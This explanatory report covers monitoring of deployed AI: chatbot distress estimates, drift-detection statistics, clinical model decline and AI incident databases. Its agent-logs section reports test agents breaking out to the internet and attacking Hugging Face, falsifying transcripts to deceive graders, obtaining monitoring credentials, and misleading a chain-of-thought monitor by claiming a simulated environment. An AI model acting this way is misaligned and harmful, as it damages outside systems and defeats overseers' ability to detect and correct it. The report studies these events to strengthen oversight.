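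Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models, because the kinds of people who leave ratings, or their trust in AI, may also have changed.

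### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The best-known figures from live monitoring are OpenAI's estimates of October 2025. The company first wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to the properties of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies, and outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train its model and to measure the results, so a "substandard" reply below is one that does not fully comply with them.

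| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in substandard replies in live use | Fall in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's published test scores. In mental health, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. The falls in live use, for the same update, are smaller in two of the three areas. The tests consist of deliberately hard cases, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the earlier model had plenty of room for improvement.

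The shares of users can't be added together, because one person can show signs of several problems. They are small, but Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million in 2025, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

A little arithmetic shows why OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement could move these figures. If *p* is the true share of users in a category, *s* the sensitivity of the detector and *c* its specificity, the measured share is:

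m = s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p)

Suppose that 0.10% of users are at risk and the detector correctly flags 80% of them, or 0.08% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, the measured share is 0.15%. If the team then rewrites the instructions and the detector wrongly flags only 0.03%, the measured share falls to 0.11%, a drop of more than a quarter with no change in anyone's behaviour. The clinicians' check of the chatbot Ash, with its 594 harmless conversations, was far too small to detect this change in specificity from 99.93% to 99.97%.

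OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for the detectors' errors. OpenAI does acknowledge that finding a useful share of the true cases means accepting false alarms. A later section discusses what this means for an individual flag.

Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave a new user count but no new rates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long, simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Because the conversations were simulated, the result does not measure how many people are in distress. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the lack of public knowledge in large part on the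 companies' "intentional opacity".

Even a new figure would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's traffic and its measuring software both change over time. A provider could separate the two effects by running its old and new methods on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

Figures from different companies are no easier to compare. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania and the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of reality are close only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour could mislead someone.

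### Logs of AI agents

An agent's log records its reasoning, the commands it gave to its tools and the results. Software can check the log while the agent works, when an action can still be blocked, or search it afterwards. In 2026, models under test entered outside systems, and several companies learned from these incidents how useful such checks were.

The largest case was at OpenAI, where agents in an internal cybersecurity test in July got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs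 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe what the company noticed and when.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
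| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought down an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service and tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of credentials | An investigation linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to it. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

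OpenAI already monitored most of its internal programming agents with software that reads their chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the software on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible but a judgement in hindsight. For its wider review of training and test logs, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and a monitor adjusted after an incident will naturally do well on that incident. The alerts in May and June are another reason for caution, because more alerts would have helped only if somebody had acted on them.

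OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and described three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic explained in September that it had found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 past transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

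Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about this type of incident, but a search for internet access wouldn't find misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's systems.

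Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. In this check, its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers that supervise its programming agent would have blocked two of them. The tests ran without the safeguards of the released products, so they had none of this protection.

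New monitors that search chains of thought after the fact would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A monitor that sees an agent's actions but not its explanation of them may therefore be harder to mislead. But it would miss an agent's open statements that it is about to break a rule, which many of OpenAI's agents made, so it makes sense to run both kinds of monitor.

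The logs may also be wrong. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the software they believed would grade their work. According to Axios, agents also gained access to credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A log is much better evidence if the agent cannot change it.

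METR's investigation shows that such logs are hard to analyze. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

These incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The incidents do show that a company with a working monitor can still learn of an intrusion late. In September OpenAI promised to report its models' misbehaviour more systematically, from development to public use, even when it harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals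 six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

### Gaps in coverage

Most published figures describe individual consumers. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their results, and Williams and colleagues left them out of their simulations of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans. Anthropic runs Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, but it exempts certain organisations, including trusted ones whose data it has agreed by contract not to retain.

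The missing traffic isn't a random sample. A vulnerable person who talks to a retailer's or clinic's chatbot built on one of these models may not appear in any provider's statistics, and the deployer may hold the only complete record. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring, along with the difficulty of keeping logs when a system runs across many computers.

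When a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without monitoring, and the provider cannot see how it is used. OpenAI expects openly available models to match the capabilities of its July agents soon, so the use that no provider can observe will involve increasingly dangerous capabilities.

People can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary. Clio can connect accounts that behave alike, but it can't connect a conversation with Claude to one with another company's model. The OpenAI agents posed a similar problem within a single company, because a monitor that checked one agent's log at a time would have captured only a small part of a joint attack.

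Even a complete conversation may not reveal what the user wants, since a security researcher and a thief can ask the same question in the same words. It also doesn't show what happens after the conversation ends. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to return and tell it.

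Summaries can also miss rare events. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so a single catastrophic misuse would probably not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove a harmful pattern is absent.

### Privacy and detail

Some of these gaps are deliberate. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a language model deletes summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups, but this doesn't guarantee that none will get through. Techniques such as differential privacy put a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person, but they are difficult to apply to written summaries.

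These protections also remove information an investigator would want. A minimum group size hides lone abusers along with lone patients, and deleting identifying details can remove discussions of public figures and organisations. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum size and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Outsiders can read the research version, but they can't inspect the safety version that leads to bans.

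Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to studying one conversation at a time. They expect the effects of relying on a chatbot to build up as a person repeatedly acts on distorted beliefs or someone else's values. They would have had to follow the same people for months to measure that.

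## How can a drop in a deployed system's performance be detected?

Logs record what a system did, but often not whether it was right. If the system makes predictions, the organisation may later be able to compare them with outcomes, such as whether a patient developed sepsis or a borrower repaid a loan. The hard part is detecting a decline early without raising a false alarm every few months.

### Changes in inputs and changes in what they mean

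Performance can fall even if the model hasn't changed, because the overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of case is as well as how often the model fails on it. Drift in the inputs changes the mix of cases. For example, if a lender starts advertising to students, it will get more applicants with short credit histories, and a model that judges such applicants badly will make more mistakes overall.

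Drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers changes the failure rates themselves. In a recession, people with good records lose their jobs, so an application that used to signal a safe borrower now carries a higher risk of default, even if it looks the same as before. A lender can measure the mix of applicants immediately but must wait to learn who defaulted before it can measure the new failure rates.

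Sometimes only the overall level of risk has changed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict which borrowers will pay off a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model may predict too few early repayments while still ranking the loans correctly. Raising all its predictions would fix this. But if its scores no longer distinguish the loans repaid early from the rest, the lender has to review the model.

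### Why correct answers arrive late

A borrower may take years to default, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Employers similarly may need a year to judge a new employee, and they don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. If a hiring model rejected many excellent people, the company's performance reviews could fail to show it.

Medical staff can usually check predictions sooner. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Staff could check predictions of sudden deterioration after 24 to 72 hours and predictions of sepsis after 3 to 14 days. Confirming a specialist diagnosis took 2 to 8 weeks.

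Some medical labels never become available, and others depend on the system being tested. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as not having it. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals installed the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

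Acting on an alarm also complicates later measurements. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues asked how to monitor drift when monitoring quickly leads to interventions. If a hospital treats every patient the model flags, fewer of those patients will deteriorate, and a useful model can appear to be getting worse.

### The population stability index

Since outcomes are late, many organisations watch the inputs. Credit teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of cases with the mix in a reference period. Software divides the cases into groups, for example by credit score, and calculates:

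PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the actual share of current cases in group *i*, and eᵢ is the share expected from the reference period. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The customary threshold for a first alert is 0.1.

Suppose a lender has three groups of applicants, and its model makes more mistakes on group C:

| Group | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index | Error rate |
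|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 5% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | 8% before, 9.5% now |

The index is about 0.06, so there is no alert. But the error rate has risen from 8% to 9.5%, an increase of almost a fifth.

A much larger shift can be harmless. If the shares had moved from 50/30/20 to 20/60/20, the index would be 0.48, nearly five times the alert level, but the error rate would still be 8% because the model is equally accurate on groups A and B. If the shares had stayed the same while the error rate in group A tripled to 15%, the index would be zero even though the overall error rate had risen to 13%.

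The formula contains no error rates, so no choice of threshold will fix this. Random variation also raises the index. With ten groups of equal size and only 100 cases a month, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09.

Xu tested the index on simulated portfolios of 4,000 loans over 144 months, in which the relation between scores and outcomes never changed. At the customary thresholds, the index raised an alarm in every run. But all the runs used the same sequence of portfolios, so they amount to one example rather than hundreds. The index is still useful as a low-effort prompt to check who is applying, and a lender that knows its error rate for each group of applicants can immediately estimate how much a shift in the mix of groups has hurt performance.

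### Why frequent checks produce false alarms

Once outcomes arrive, the operator can recalculate the error rate every month and investigate if it looks too high. However, a conventional 95% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so over 36 independent monthly checks the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

Xu ran simulations in which the relation between scores and outcomes stayed constant. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in any one month, but they contained it in all 36 months in only 14% to 18% of runs.

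Real dashboards also fluctuate a lot. Xu studied a model of mortgages from Freddie Mac, the US mortgage company, and retrained it every January. For each month, Xu kept the actual loans and number of early repayments but randomly drew which loans were repaid early, holding constant the strength of the relation between the model's predictions and early repayment. These artificial months reproduced 78% of the variance in the model's monthly AUROC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The uncertainty is wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but most of the movement on such a chart probably doesn't mean that the relation has changed.

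A team that plans exactly 36 checks can give each one a thirty-sixth of the permitted error. In Xu's simulations, this brought the share of runs without a miss back to about 95% but made the intervals 50% to 70% wider. This method doesn't work for a team that intends to monitor for as long as the system runs.

### Bounds that hold at every check

An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks it or how long the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains such monitors in terms of betting.

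Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a system's error rate is at most 8%. Each time someone checks a case, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.1875 if the system was wrong and by about 0.984 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 8%, the bet is fair:

0.08 × 1.1875 + 0.92 × 0.984 ≈ 1

At a lower error rate, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, fair bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A monitor that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

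If the error rate has risen to 9.5%, as it did for the lender above, the money tends to grow, reaching $20 after roughly 2,100 labelled cases. If the error rate has doubled to 16%, a bet designed for that rate reaches $20 after only about 90 cases. In practice, the new rate isn't known in advance, so monitors spread the money over several bets or adjust the bets as evidence comes in.

The number of cases matters because labels are scarce. A hospital that checks ten cases a week would need about four years to detect the rise from 8% to 9.5%. No statistical method can completely solve this problem, because a small change is hard to distinguish from random variation.

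Xu shows that a cautious monitor can be slow. One monitor in the study tracks only how strongly the scores are related to early repayment. When Xu simulated a severe weakening of that relation, the monitor took a median of 45 months to raise the alarm. A conventional chart that adds up deviations over time took 16 months, but it also raised the alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall level of repayments had risen. A lender using that chart would have reacted sooner but would often have investigated the wrong problem.

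Another of Xu's rules, which monitored real mortgages from January 2016, signalled in April 2018 that a model unchanged since 2015 was performing worse. In simulations without any change, the rule signalled in under 2% of full-length runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced supervised risk monitoring in 2022 to apply anytime-valid bounds to a deployed model's average loss. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the method and extend it. It needs:

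- labelled cases from a period when the model was known to work well
- at least one new labelled case from live use at every step
- a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one
- a tolerance ε, the rise in average loss that the organisation will accept
- a limit δ on the chance of a false alarm.

From the old cases, software calculates an upper bound U₀ on the model's original loss. From the live cases, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss from the start of monitoring to step *t*. It raises the alarm when:

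Lₜ > U₀ + ε

An alarm means that even a favourable estimate of the loss on live data is higher than an unfavourable estimate of the loss on the original data plus a tolerance, ε. If the average loss in use never exceeds the original loss by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs or the correct answers change over time.

The method depends heavily on the number of old cases. One simple version of U₀ adds √(ln(1/δ₀) / 2n) to the measured loss, where *n* is that number and δ₀ is the part of the false-alarm limit reserved for this bound. With 1,000 old cases, a measured error rate of 8% and δ₀ of 5%, U₀ is 11.9%. The monitor would then almost certainly fail to detect a rise to 9.5%, however many live cases the organisation labelled. With 10,000 old cases, U₀ falls to 9.2%, and the monitor could eventually detect the rise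 if the tolerance were close to zero.

A long good record also delays the alarm, because Lₜ concerns the average over the whole period. Suppose a system has an error rate of 8% for 1,000 steps, then jumps to 20%, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The average passes the 10% limit only after another 200 steps. If the jump came after 10,000 steps, this would take 2,000. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they want to detect lasting decline, and they note that other methods track the current loss instead. For a system that can fail suddenly, an organisation would be wise to use one of those methods too, or to restart the average from time to time and account for the extra chances of a false alarm.

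### Adding cheap labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a second model to guess the labels of cases that nobody has checked. A few true labels then correct the guesses. At each step, software estimates the loss as:

estimate = η · G + T − η · H

- G is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, according to the guessed labels.
- T is the average loss on the labelled cases, according to the true labels.
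- H is the average loss on those same labelled cases, according to the guessed labels.
- η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

Suppose η = 1 and the guesses give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the guesses give 11% but the true labels give 9%. The guesses are two points too high there, so subtracting two points from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the true labels.

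The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, because the correction removes the model's bias. This means the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model's guesses are. Good guesses make the estimate vary less, so the alarm can come sooner. Software can adjust η as it goes, provided it uses only data from earlier steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first experiment, they added increasing noise to the pictures an image classifier had to sort. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the supervised version. A third method, which used no new labels, never raised an alarm. When they replaced the second model's guesses with the classifier's own confidence and used a different measure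 of loss, the first two methods raised the alarm at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

The second experiment monitored a small language model answering questions. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions that it couldn't answer correctly. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the guessed labels and 530 without them. The timing also depended on the choice of second model. With η adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model tested.

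The guessed labels shortened the delay only modestly, by about 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second, and both methods still took well over 100 steps to detect the problem. The standard settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. An organisation that wanted to reduce that chance to 5% would have to wait longer for detection.

The guesses can slow detection. They widen the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bounds. At η = 1, the range is three times as wide as for the true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the guesses reduce the variation enough to offset the looser bounds.

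Getting the labels is likely to be a bigger problem than the mathematics. The guarantee assumes a fresh random sample of live cases with correct labels at every step. A lender that knows only how its approved customers behaved lacks such a sample, as does a hospital that checks only the patients its model flagged. If labels take eight weeks to arrive, the alarm will be at least eight weeks late. An LLM judge could supply labels immediately, but the guarantee would then apply to performance as measured by the judge's labels, including any that are wrong.

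The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same population. If staff label the easy cases first, the correction will be wrong for the difficult ones, and more unlabelled data won't help. An organisation can avoid this by choosing which cases to label at random, before anyone has looked at them, and then labelling all of them.

### Four hospital systems after validation

Kopanitsa compared the four clinical systems' performance before release with their performance over 18 to 24 months of routine use. Nobody changed the models, input definitions or alert thresholds during that time.

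| What the system predicts | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The "after six months" columns cover all use after that point. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. A slope of 1 is ideal, and the sepsis model's slope of 0.69 means it exaggerated the differences in risk between patients.

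The sepsis model's calibration worsened before its ability to rank patients by risk did. In its first six months of use, its AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as at validation, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.86. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen little wrong. Yet clinicians act when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold, so wrong risk estimates can change who gets attention even if the model still ranks patients well.

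The decline was much more strongly associated with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, than with patients' demographics. In the sepsis system, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.38 standard deviations in the calibration slope, compared with 0.04 for a shift in demographics. A stability index calculated on age and sex would probably have missed the problem. Software can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting for a diagnosis.

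This is one author's study of four anonymous systems in one organisation, and it doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline. Two measurements that both worsen over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other, although the main combined analysis adjusted for time. But counting missing inputs takes so little effort that a hospital hardly needs proof before starting.

A deployed system can perform about as well as its developer reported. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had installed the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version had done much worse at one large academic centre, with an AUROC of 0.63, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there, and more than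 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

The newer version's results varied with the patients. Its AUROC was 0.90 and 0.92 in the two health systems where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 in the two specialist centres, where most began later. A hospital whose mix of patients changed could see a similar difference without any change in the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own past patients, and the researchers collected their data immediately after installation, so the study can't show how well the model will perform over several years.

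## What do incident reports add?

Tests and monitoring mostly look for harms that somebody has already thought of. An incident report starts with an event in which an AI system hurt or misled someone, or nearly did. Databases collect these reports, and software counts them by month, company or type of harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) used such counts to report that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total. Because these figures count reports, they can't show by themselves whether AI systems have become more dangerous.

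### Three collections

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates nearly all of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the events concern AI.
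2. A small language model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models sort the individual articles in the same way. If most of them disagree with the event's label, the label changes.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type and severity of harm.
5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge the new one with any of them.

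The MIT AI Incident Tracker doesn't look for events. Its language models label incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and severity, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what finds an event | Volunteers | Software that scans the news | Takes incidents from the AI Incident Database |
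| Who or what sorts it | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with human spot-checks |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Incidents, where AI led to harm or a breach of rights, and hazards, where it plausibly could | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Size | Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | 1,600 incidents |

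The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that hazards made up 37% of the monitor's entries. A hazard can be just a speech. New entries on 2 December included Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes.

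Software can label incidents consistently but incorrectly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts and eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed at least that well with the labels the experts settled on after discussion, but that is a low standard. Four models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Better instructions brought one model up to the experts' level, but the team tested those instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them.

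### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The number of uses is the exposure, meaning how many opportunities for harm there were. In this invented example, reports double in the second year for three different reasons:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
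| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: safer system, far more use | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more news coverage | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year: more dangerous system | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell whether to fix the system, limit its use or do nothing new.

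Incident counts are hard to compare because outsiders rarely know how much each AI product is used. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-registered firms except Alphabet. That could mean that OpenAI's products are riskier, or just that hundreds of millions of people use them.

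The OECD divides the number of incidents by the total number of AI news events. Its website says this share has fallen, while its *AI incidents analysis and trends* calls it stable. Neither finding gives the rate of harm, because the share would fall if newspapers wrote twice as much about AI investment while the number of people hurt stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the exposure for one harm, in which chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or fail to discourage them. They estimated the number of chatbot users in each month of 2024 and 2025 and assumed that 0.15% of them had conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesirable replies in OpenAI's tests, which fell from about 60% to 8% over the two years.

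| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew, and the databases overstated the growth. Mengesha and colleagues gave this reading a probability of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for no clear trend. Even 58.6% may be too high, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately hard conversations rather than ordinary ones. The researchers also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. However, OpenAI's estimate that substandard replies also became rarer in live use supports the finding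 that chatbots became safer per conversation.

Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported.

### Which harms reach a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm has to pass through six stages to enter a database. Somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half the harms that reach each stage pass it, 1.6% enter the database (0.5⁶). If 60% pass each stage, 4.7% do, so the number of recorded harms roughly triples without any change in the amount of harm.

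News attention is one reason these shares change. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation records, cites research showing that coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. For AI, OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some of its 14 themes were gaining share of coverage and others were losing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as people get used to them. It describes the second effect, growing underreporting, as probably much stronger.

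Editors' choices also affect incident counts. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, compared with 108 that Atherton listed for the three months to January. But at least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor of the database, chose to search the local news there. Some of the others had happened years earlier. Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

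One event can also produce many articles. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) is one of 44 reports that the AI Incident Database files under a single incident. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count later coverage as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general commentary from the monitor's 77 entries for 2025, three cases remained.

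Companies have little reason to report their own failures. A firm that does risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while a rival that stays silent looks safer. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) lists the lack of incentives among the main barriers to reporting. Some laws now require reports of serious incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered.

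Incident reports may not include accounts from the people harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child. Incident reports can also miss slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce an event to report.

### Complaints and flaw reports

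Users can complain directly to a company without waiting for press coverage. Researchers and other testers can send flaw reports, which describe a weakness in a system whether or not it has hurt anyone. Complaints and flaw reports can both reveal problems early, but the people who send them aren't typical of everyone affected.

To complain, a person has to notice the problem, know where to write and expect it to be worth the effort. If a system harms 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 5% of those harmed in the first group complain but only 0.5% in the second, the company receives 50 complaints from one group and five from the other. Fear can also keep people quiet. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said they held back reports for fear of blame or damage to their careers. An employee who trusted a chatbot's wrong answer may have similar worries.

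The number of complaints can also change when the system hasn't. In US commercial aviation, voluntary reports tend to rise after accidents, so a surge of complaints about a chatbot might follow a news story rather than a new fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that several users may report the same problem under the EU's Digital Services Act, and that the published totals don't show which complaints led to action.

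People who send flaw reports have usually gone looking for flaws. Common Sense Media, for instance, set up accounts to test ChatGPT's alerts to parents. A tester who finds one failure in 500 attempts will probably report the failure and not the 499 successes, so such reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A flaw report that explains how to reproduce the problem can still be more useful to an engineer than hundreds of vague complaints.

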